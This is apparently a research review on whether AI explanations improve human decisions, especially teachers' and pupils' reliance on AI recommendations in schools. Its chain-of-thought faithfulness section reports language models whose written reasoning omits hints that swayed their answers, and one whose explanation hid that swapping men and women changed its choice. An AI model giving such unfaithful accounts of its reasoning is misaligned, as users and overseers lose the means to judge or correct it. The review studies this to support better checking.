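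Misjudging a beer review harms nobody. The maze study suggests that people check more when more depends on the answer, so over-reliance might be lower among doctors with real patients. But doctors also get tired and have other work to do, whereas participants in all 370 conditions had only one task. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that their findings carry over directly to high-stakes decisions.

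Errors are also far more common in these experiments than they would be with a good system. Researchers often make 20% or more of the advice wrong because they need enough errors to study. If a system made one error in 100 cases, a session of 30 cases would contain no errors about three quarters of the time, and researchers would need about 1,000 cases to see how someone handled ten errors. People who catch errors when 20% of the advice is wrong may not stay alert when only 1% is.

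Above all, participants usually have no information about a case beyond what the AI has. They see the same review or maze that the AI was given. Even the doctors in the heart-sound trial could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms. So the experiments rarely test explanations where the argument for them is strongest, which is when the decision-maker has relevant information that the system lacks. Researchers could test this by giving each participant such a fact and seeing whether an explanation makes them more likely to overrule the AI when they should.

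## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, which most people prefer to a list of figures. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 93% of general users found written versions of SHAP attributions more convincing than the attributions alone. The written versions also helped people understand the model's reasoning, but did not change whether they agreed with its decisions.

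A language model can also write a rationale for almost any answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used this ability to generate four replies to each of several everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Each decision was defended twice, once for each of the two values in conflict, which in the birthday dilemma were caring for others and personal achievement. A placement system could similarly produce a sensible paragraph in favour of either mathematics group, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

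Finally, the rationale may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and useful if it helps the reader do something, such as decide accurately. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, but these aren't necessarily faithful or useful.

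### Rationales and people's accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that mattered most. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence hardly changed. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

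The other two experiments compared different kinds of support. One gave similar puzzles to 100 students, and the other gave 80 students logic questions from a law school admission test. Each group had 20 students. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

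| Task and support | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: written rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

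On the puzzles, students with rationales recovered from 13 of 80 errors and students with probabilities from 30 of 80, but recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups that had AI support (p = .055). The two groups also received advice from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the rationales, while a network trained on such puzzles produced the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also selected the ten puzzles separately for each group. Students with rationales may have recovered less often because the errors they faced were harder to spot.

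On the logic questions, students who read rationales did best. They agreed more with right answers and recovered more often from wrong ones, as we would expect if they were better at telling the two apart. They were also the only group to be more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. But the groups were small, and the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. The evidence that rationales helped students catch errors is therefore less secure than the table suggests.

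Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because a reader has to translate a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes. The content of the rationales may also matter. The researchers asked for a few lines on the best answer to each puzzle, but for the logic questions they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four answers. Students could therefore read about the right answer even when the AI had chosen another. The researchers didn't test rationales that defended only the AI's choice, so they couldn't measure how much this helped.

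Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy in a larger experiment with 320 people. Half of them predicted whether secondary school students would pass a class, using facts such as study time, absences and parents' education. The other half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a rationale that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The rationale appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

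People who saw neutral rationales followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the extreme version slowed people down. Overall accuracy didn't differ measurably between the groups. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so it raises the concern that rationales make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but doesn't firmly prove it.

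The participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues had suggested that such feedback makes explanations useful, but here the explanations did not help even with feedback. Six practice cases and twenty further ones may have been too few to learn from. There may also have been little to learn, since GPT-4o predicted the outcome correctly for two thirds of the students, and some of the others probably passed or failed for reasons not in the data. A rationale that mentions a student's regular study and few absences only repeats information already on the screen.

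*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* asked 240 people to judge whether 16 used-car asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Rationales raised accuracy by increasing the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, without a detectable change in how often they rejected wrong advice. The paper warns against treating this as evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and in more than two-thirds of those the advice was right. Accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, so all of them would have done better by accepting all the advice.

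Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed correct advice more often than those who did not (80.0% compared with 70.8%), but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). Agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. The same model had produced both assessments, so both could contain the same mistakes. A teacher could be misled in the same way if one system wrote separate paragraphs about a pupil's test and his homework, and both recommended the remedial group.

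### Moral and personal advice

Many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed right answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then compared three AI advisers on eight dilemmas. One adviser recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared about less. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. For someone who puts family first, it might recommend taking a promotion because the extra money would help the children.

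People chose the third adviser most often when asked whom they would consult (40% of choices, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched on both and 29% for the one that matched only on the decision), possibly because they want advice to show them an alternative in terms they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what the person would do. Someone who values family may still want the promotion, in which case the adviser meant to oppose them agreed with them.

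The preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks. They chose no adviser in 12% of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks were different, but the 12% and 38% figures come from the same six tasks.

The experiment measured which adviser people preferred. It did not test whether they followed the advice or decided well, but it gives some reason for caution about rationales tailored to the reader. A placement also depends partly on values, and a system that knew a teacher's values could defend either placement in terms that appealed to her.

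### How researchers test faithfulness

Many recent language models write out long step-by-step working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers use several indirect tests to check whether it is. They cannot compare it with the true explanation, because nobody can read that off the model's internal numbers.

One experiment is to change a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of replacing a statement with its opposite. If a model has written that a boy has not mastered fractions, researchers can change this to say that he has. If the model still recommends the remedial group, that statement was not a reason for the recommendation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly inserts errors into the reasoning to see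 whether they affect what follows.

Researchers can also ask the model what change to the input would have changed its answer, and then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts the explanation as faithful if the answer changes. A school that tries this should repeat the test, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence.

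In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports those figures, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average was 53.9%. For example, if a teacher tells a chatbot that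 an essay deserves a B and asks for a second opinion, the chatbot may agree because of what she said but give only reasons about the essay's structure.

Even if the chain of thought mentions a hint, the answer shown to the user may not. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced answers. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought contained words referring to the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The study searched for keywords, so a reference to the hint was not always an admission that it had influenced the answer. Still, a user who reads only the final answer is likely to miss influences that the chain of thought reveals.

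Young's results also depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a hint can visibly change the reasoning even if the model never mentions it. In one example, the model considered glaciers and grasslands before it saw the hint, but afterwards skipped them and gave the hinted answer. Its reasoning was incomplete but may still have helped it reach the answer.

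Faithfulness also varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. At other times, a model reaches an answer early and keeps writing. A model may need to write out the steps of a difficult proof, but it probably doesn't need written reasoning to predict from a few facts that a student will pass. If so, the rationales for simple recommendations are the least reliable record of how the model reached them.

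### Whether a rationale predicts what the model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a more favourable account. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model says that one patient has heart disease and another does not, and the patients differ only in age. A good explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age. Their score is the share of an observer's errors that the explanation removes:

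normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations written by 18 language models helped observers predict those models' answers. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly about health, income and business, and measured the gain as the percentage reduction in wrong predictions. For example, if an observer predicts a model's answers correctly 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, wrong predictions fall from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. But the observers were other AI models, so the experiment does not show that people would learn as much from the explanations.

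When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain was still about 90% as large. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on a model's special knowledge of itself. Capable models probably rely on many of the same considerations, so one can often explain another's answer. The advantage of a model's own explanation was small but appeared in all five model families.

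Some explanations misled all the observers, in about 15% of cases for the weakest model and 6% to 9% for the more capable ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Nobody could have discovered this from the first explanation. A school that wants to know whether a pupil's sex affects an AI's marks should therefore change the stated sex in a sample of cases and compare the marks.

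Developers could publish the results of such tests, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that, as of November 2026, no leading developer reported a comprehensive set. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but used different methods, and Google DeepMind did not report them systematically in its safety framework reports. A school therefore has no simple way to compare how faithful the explanations are in the products it might buy.

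### Why an unfaithful rationale can still help

Fok and Weld argue that a person can check an explanation's claims even if the explanation is unfaithful. If a chatbot marks an essay down because the second paragraph gives no evidence for its main claim, the teacher can read the paragraph to check. Differences in how easily claims can be checked may explain why rationales did better on logic questions than on car prices. A student can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself, while a used-car buyer can confirm the mileage but not whether it justifies the price. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* offers a similar explanation of its results, which is that its rationales described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

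Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that qualified experts test AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of trying to explain opaque models afterwards. This is a good way to decide whether to buy a marking system, but it is harder to apply to a single placement, which a school can rarely prove right or wrong. The teacher can at least check whether the claims in the rationale are true.

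Checking the claims in a rationale does not show whether the AI treated the pupil fairly. Suppose a system gives lower marks to essays that use a regional dialect, and its rationale for one of them mentions only a lack of evidence. The essay does lack evidence, so the teacher finds the criticism correct. But the system may have overlooked the same fault in essays written in standard English. An unfaithful rationale can therefore help a teacher judge an essay while concealing why the pupil got a lower mark than his classmates.

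A rationale can also direct attention away from what it omits. The teacher may confirm three statements about a boy's marks and not think to ask about his recent illness. She would do better to note what she knows about him before reading the rationale, and then look for what it leaves out.

### Sources as an alternative

A system can show people the evidence instead of describing it. *Show me the evidence* tested this with 208 people and eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure, and participants could open the two documents it had used. One group also read a rationale for the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third got no explanation. Participants then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

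Participants used right verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gap between the two rates was about 37 percentage points with a rationale, 37 with no explanation and 39 with an explanation of the uncertainty. But 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw a rationale, so reading a fluent summary seems to have partly replaced reading the originals.

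This study, which is part of Sun's thesis, has encouraging results about evidence but does not prove that evidence reduces reliance. Every group could open the documents, so there was no group without them for comparison. People who reported using the evidence more tended to trust the AI less (r = −0.29), but they may have checked it because they already distrusted the AI. The paper also reports a correlation between trust and reliance that is positive for all participants together but negative within each of the three groups, which is hard to explain given how similar the groups were.

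Making the sources easy to open probably matters. In earlier research reviewed in the paper, answers with links to sources were associated with less over-reliance, although people clicked on a link only 22% to 28% of the time. They may have taken the presence of a respectable source as a sign of accuracy. In the new study, the documents were on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign of reliability, although statistics prove little if the reader does not know who produced them.

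A marking system could apply this by quoting the relevant sentences of a pupil's essay beside each criticism. When recommending a placement, it could show the pupil's answers in the fractions test instead of stating that he has not mastered fractions. The teacher might then notice that he made the same small mistake four times.

### Stated uncertainty and arguments on both sides

A statement of uncertainty is quicker to read than a rationale, but it is useful only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. Participants in *Show me the evidence* used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The researchers had made both kinds of verdict equally likely to be correct, so using fewer of the uncertain ones did not help people choose better. Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help either, and some participants found the explanations contradictory.

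The results from Cohen and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to its wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. On the puzzles, the other model spread its probabilities more widely. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that the students achieved, if the AI's answer had been used whenever its first choice led the second by more than 10 percentage points and the student's answer had been used otherwise. The figure comes from only 20 students, but it suggests that uncertainty could instead be used to choose which cases a person should decide. A school would first have to check, on past cases, that the system's errors are concentrated where it is uncertain.

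A system can also present the case for each option, so that the AI's choice isn't the only one with reasons attached. The rationales that covered every answer to the logic questions are a promising example. But in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the hand-picked highlights showed evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure, and they did not improve overall accuracy. The reader still has to decide which case is stronger, and a language model can write a plausible case for a bad option.

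Explanations that give both sides are probably most useful when the reader can check both or add something to one of them. If a teacher is deciding whether to place a boy in the remedial group or the ordinary one, the system might give his fractions mark as a reason for the remedial group and his steady improvement since September as a reason for the ordinary one. The teacher can look up both, and she may know that he has started working with a tutor.

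## Experiments with tutors, teachers and students

Tutors and teachers have a professional reason to judge AI advice well, and they have training that most participants in online experiments lack. Few researchers have tested explained advice on them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI Knows Best?*, comparing 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants who were not tutors.

Participants read short messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Everyone first took a short lesson, which taught that effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" is not enough. Two senior tutors had already labelled the messages, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

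Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI. In the other four, participants saw GPT-4's verdict alone, with a written rationale, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4 judged 16 of every 20 correctly.

| Support | Tutors' errors when the AI was wrong | Tutors' errors when the AI was right | Tutors' accuracy | Tutors' seconds per message | Online participants' accuracy |
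|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 25.1% | 69.6% | 6.7 | 71.4% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% | 5.9 | 74.2% |
| Verdict and rationale | 75.0% | 15.6% | 72.6% | 10.3 | 74.8% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 20.2% | 70.7% | 11.1 | 76.2% |
| Verdict and both | 71.8% | 16.0% | 72.9% | 11.9 | 76.8% |

The rationale made tutors follow both right and wrong verdicts more often. They followed wrong verdicts 75% of the time instead of 66%, and right ones 84% instead of 79%. In every 100 messages, they accepted about four more right verdicts and two more wrong ones. Accuracy rose by about two points, but explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. The gap between the two rates, which measures discernment, shrank from 13 points to 9. Across all 95 participants, the rationale's effects on both rates were statistically significant, while highlighting had no clear effect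 on either.

The 75% overstates how often the advice misled people. Without any AI, tutors already misjudged 52% of the messages that the AI got wrong, which is no better than chance. The AI's verdict raised that error rate by about 14 percentage points, and its rationale by another 9.

Tutors also took longer when they read the rationale, spending about 10 seconds on each message instead of 6. Over 100 messages, they would spend seven more minutes and get perhaps two more right. Chen and colleagues wonder whether busy teachers would skip the explanations and just follow the AI. A supervisor who has to tell a trainee why his praise fell short might still want the rationale, but the experiment did not measure how well people could justify their answers.

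### Why the tutors did worse

The online participants were more accurate overall, at 74.7% compared with 71.2% for the tutors. Without AI the two groups scored about the same, so most of the difference came from how they treated the advice. When shown only the AI's verdict, tutors rejected 21% of right verdicts and online participants rejected 13%. Tutors also rejected more of the wrong verdicts (34% compared with 25%), but there were four times as many right ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. Such confidence would have been misplaced, because on their own the tutors were 10 points less accurate than the AI.

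This doesn't prove that expertise is a disadvantage, because the groups also differed in age (the tutors averaged 22 and the online participants 39) and probably in other ways. A test of whether AI helped one group more than the other found no clear difference.

The tutors may also have had their own ideas about good praise. GPT-4o, a later model, scored 85% on the task when the researchers gave it written guidelines and a few labelled examples, but only 65% with the guidelines alone. This suggests that the right answers depended partly on conventions that the guidelines didn't capture. If an experienced tutor disagreed with those conventions, the resulting answers would count as wrong.

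No group matched the AI's 80% accuracy, because people who saw its verdicts rejected more correct ones than wrong ones. Per 100 messages, tutors who saw a rationale caught 5 of the AI's 20 errors but rejected 12 or 13 correct verdicts. Online participants who saw both kinds of explanation came closest, catching 3 errors and rejecting 7 correct verdicts. People had little basis for telling which verdicts were wrong, because the AI's errors were on messages that people also found hard, and nobody had information about the student that the AI lacked.

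The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes and be even harder to improve on. Chen and colleagues ask whether such decisions need a person at all, since several models voting together might do better still. In their test, a vote among three models scored 88.9%, barely more than the best single model's 88.4%. They also ask who would be accountable for the errors.

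### Whether learners trust and accept explained recommendations

A pupil must decide whether to do a recommended exercise, and there is often no single right choice. Researchers have therefore mostly measured whether explanations make learners trust a system or accept its recommendations.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, gave 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 recommended exercises on a mathematics website called Wiski. Twelve pupils saw a real explanation, with a statement that the exercise matched their level, an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many attempts similar pupils had needed. Another 12 saw a placebo sentence stating that Wiski recommended the exercise because its algorithm had calculated this. The other 13 saw no explanation.

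Pupils who received real explanations scored higher than both other groups on a trust scale that averaged several questions, but not significantly higher when the researchers asked directly whether they trusted the recommendations. Part of the scale measured how transparent the website seemed, which a real explanation would almost certainly improve.

Pupils who saw no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those who saw either a real explanation or the placebo, a sentence that contained no reason. The placebo apparently made pupils more willing to accept a recommendation, although it did not measurably increase their trust. The groups were very small, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result fits the earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which highlighting random words raised people's accuracy almost as much as highlighting the relevant ones. A school that counted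 only accepted recommendations could not tell whether its pupils had thought about the reasons.

Some pupils were satisfied with the placebo, while others saw through it and asked for a proper explanation. Two pupils who had received no explanation thought they had been given one.

*Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* reports a later experiment on the same website, in which some pupils could ask for easier or harder exercises. This control did not change their trust by itself, but trust rose among pupils who also saw a chart of how their answers and adjustments had changed their estimated level. The researchers analysed results from 71 pupils, who each did only six exercises.

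The website estimated levels with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. Each pupil has a rating L and each exercise a rating E, and the estimated chance of a right answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − L)/400))

The website recommended exercises for which P was closest to 0.7, meaning those rated about 147 points below the pupil. After each answer, the pupil's rating changed by 160 × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A pupil with a 70% chance therefore gained 48 points if he was right and lost 112 if he was wrong. The chart accurately showed him why his next exercises were harder or easier. But Wiski kept only one overall rating for each pupil, so no explanation based on it could show him that he was weak in fractions.

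Students have more reason to question a system that marks their work. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in an introductory computing course at an American university. Students described in plain English what a piece of code did, and GPT-4 marked their descriptions and suggested improvements. One group of 81 students also read how the researchers had developed and tested the grader, took a short quiz on this, and saw the grader's past accuracy beside each question. The other 74 students were told only that an AI was marking their work.

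On a scale from −2 to 2, students who had this information rated the accuracy of the marking at 0.90, compared with 0.59 in the other group. They were no more willing to let the AI mark their exams (0.78 compared with 0.84), and they did no better on a final test.

The higher accuracy rating may only mean that students remembered what they had read. The researchers had told them that the grader was about as accurate as a person, quizzed them on its accuracy, and then asked whether the marking had been accurate. The other eight survey questions showed no clear difference. The information was also about the grader in general, so it could not help a student tell whether a particular mark was wrong.

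Students need help noticing when AI marking is wrong. Orgill and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues (2023) that deliberately included marking errors. When the system accepted a wrong answer, students learned less, because they seldom suspected a mistake. When it rejected a right answer, only some students were affected. The notice in the newer trial encouraged students to reword answers the AI had marked wrong, but it did not suggest double-checking those marked right.

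In *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation*, Chau, Yu and colleagues (2025) recommended five courses from different departments to each of 53 Berkeley undergraduates, so that some would be surprising. For each course, 28 of the students also saw up to seven skills they had met in earlier courses and up to seven new ones. Their average interest in the courses was 2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for students who saw no skills. According to the abstract, the explanations increased interest in highly unexpected courses, but the paper's analysis shows an increase of only 0.22 points, which was not significant (p = .304).

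Among students who had not yet chosen a major, 16% of answers were neutral with explanations and 37% without. Chau and colleagues think the explanations made these students more confident in their decisions. But only 15 students in the study had no major, and six of them were in the group without explanations. Firmer opinions are also not necessarily better. Chau and colleagues suggest tracking which courses students take, which would be more informative, although timetable clashes and full classes would also affect the result.

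### Whether explained recommendations help students learn

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, tested explanations in a program that teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as fitting classes into a timetable without clashes. The program monitors how students use it and gives hints about study habits to those it predicts are not learning much, such as to use the reset button less. An earlier trial had found that students learned more with these hints than without them.

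Students in one group could open an explanation of each hint. In up to six pages, it covered why the program had classed the student as a slow learner and how it had chosen the hint. One page showed how the program calculated the student's "lower learning" score. In the paper's example, the rules that matched the student's behaviour had a combined weight of 432 out of a possible 1,383, which gave a score of 0.31.

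The researchers compared 24 students who had opened at least one explanation with 17 who had none available. The first group trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and was keener to have them again, but did not report a significantly better understanding of why they had received them. Both groups learned about the same amount. Between tests before and after the session, the first group gained 49% of the marks they could have gained, compared with 45% for the second (p = .7).

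Even the finding of higher trust is uncertain, because the researchers left out six students who could have opened an explanation but never did. Some of them had not wanted the hints at all. Similar students remained in the comparison group, where they would have lowered the average ratings.

This is the study mentioned earlier, in which explanations seemed to help less conscientious students learn but not more conscientious ones. The researchers tested whether any of 11 personal characteristics changed the effect of explanations on learning, and only conscientiousness appeared to. With 11 independent tests, there is a 43% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

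A follow-up study gives the idea some support. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, adapted the explanations for students who were less conscientious or less fond of effortful thinking, because such students rarely open explanations. These students then used the explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more. Other students may need different changes. In the first study, explanations made the hints less confusing for strong readers but more confusing for weak ones, probably because the explanations contained so much text.

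*Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test in a Japanese high school. Over a short holiday, 276 pupils aged 15 and 16 practised for a school test on geometry and equations, using exercises recommended by a program. In three classes, the program also showed pupils how well they had mastered each mathematical concept, how hard each exercise would be for them, and how much it should improve their mastery. The other four classes saw only the recommendations.

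Relative to their year group, pupils who saw explanations did better than in an earlier exam, and the others did worse. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly five marks out of 100. Both groups solved about the same number of exercises (28 and 27 on average), so extra practice does not account for the gap. Dai and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped pupils keep track of what they knew and choose suitable exercises. *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation* (2022) reports an earlier trial of explained recommendations at a Japanese high school, in which pupils clicked on more recommended exercises when they saw explanations. In the newer trial, neither the difference in clicks nor the difference in trust was significant.

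The gain in test results justifies a trial with many more classes, but it doesn't establish that explanations improve learning. The p-value was .048 in a one-sided test and would be about .10 in a two-sided test, which also allows for harm. The researchers assigned whole classes, so one unusually good teacher could have produced much of the gap. They also analysed only pupils who had used the program and taken both tests. This was 65% of the pupils in the classes with explanations and 51% in the others, so the two groups may have differed in diligence.

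### Explaining the subject and explaining the recommendation

Suppose a boy adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7. A program could explain the subject by showing him that thirds and quarters are pieces of different sizes, so he has to convert them to twelfths before he can add them. It could also explain its recommendation by showing him that it chose his next exercise because he has made this mistake three times. He could learn from the explanation of fractions even if the program had picked the exercise at random, and the explanation of the recommendation could describe exactly why the program chose the exercise without teaching him anything about fractions.

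Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed research relevant to schools up to October 2025. They found that AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but that the effects were mixed when students later worked alone. Tutoring tools that gave step-by-step reasoning were more promising than general-purpose AI tools. This supports explaining a subject such as mathematics to students, but it provides little evidence on whether they should also be told why a program recommended an exercise.

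The same review found that automated feedback can improve human tutors' teaching and their students' results, especially when the tutors are inexperienced or have low ratings. This finding is encouraging for AI advice to tutors, but tutors can use a suggestion without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

Some trials combine the two kinds of explanation. Orgill and colleagues gave every student feedback on the work itself and varied only the information about the grader. The trial by Dai and colleagues is harder to interpret because its display of each pupil's mastery both explained the recommendations and reported the pupil's progress. The display might have helped just as much if the program had recommended nothing. To find out, researchers would need another group of pupils who saw the display but chose their own exercises.

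Trials that can answer such questions are scarce. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November 2026 update, counted 52 papers on generative AI in education that could test cause and effect. The earlier review, in March, had found 20 among more than 800 papers. Five of the new studies involved students in American schools, while the earlier review had found none that did. Schwartz's Education Week article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but that almost all came with caveats. The 52 papers cover many uses of AI, so fewer must isolate the effect of explaining a recommendation.

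Combining the results of many studies does not necessarily help. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### Arguments that these trials do not test

The trials with students mainly test one of the earlier arguments for explanation in education, that explanations can teach. The results from Dai and colleagues give this claim weak support, and those from Conati and colleagues show no overall gain.

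None of the trials tested whether explanations help pupils learn to judge for themselves. The researchers could not tell good judgement from mere acceptance because they did not measure whether pupils could recognise unsuitable recommendations. A better trial would include some recommended exercises that were far too easy or too hard and record whether pupils rejected them. After a term, the pupils could choose their own exercises without the program. Better choices by those who had seen explanations would support the argument that explanations develop judgement, but it would not be enough for them to have accepted more recommendations while they had the program.

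The argument that teachers have to give reasons is also untested. Chen and colleagues scored tutors' verdicts, not their reasons, and the tutors did not know the students. Researchers could instead ask teachers to decide on a placement for a pupil they teach and then explain the decision to a parent. Other teachers could judge whether the reasons were true and relevant to that pupil. An explanation from the AI might improve the teachers' reasons even if it changed no decisions. It might also lead teachers to repeat the AI's reasons instead of giving their own.

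Finally, none of the trials tested whether an explanation helped families challenge a mistake. Researchers could not ethically put real pupils in the wrong group, but they could show parents fictional school records, some with a wrong mark or a missing piece of homework. They could then compare how many errors parents found when given an explanation of the placement and when given only the decision. Such a trial should include parents who are still learning the school's language, since they may find it hardest to appeal.

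## What happened when schools used AI recommendations

People publicly objected to scores produced by algorithms in disputes over teacher ratings in Houston, exam grades in England and dropout warnings in Wisconsin. These disputes give some evidence on whether explanations help people challenge mistakes. All three systems were statistical models, not language models, so any explanation had to come from the people who built or used them.

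### Houston: ratings that teachers could not check

From 2011, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly on their pupils' test results. The company SAS calculated the ratings with its EVAAS model, which compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The model then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the figure was. If a teacher's pupils made 5 points less progress than average and the standard error was 2, her result was −2.5. Any result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories.

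In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. A union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, Education Week (2017) reported. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the information available to the teachers in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

Each teacher received a general description of the method, a guide to reading her report, and a list of the pupils linked to her, with the share of their teaching she was responsible for. She could have spotted a pupil who did not belong on the list, but she could not check the calculation, because it also used the scores of pupils across the state and SAS kept its software secret even from the district. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores and that a teacher could not reproduce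 her own. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

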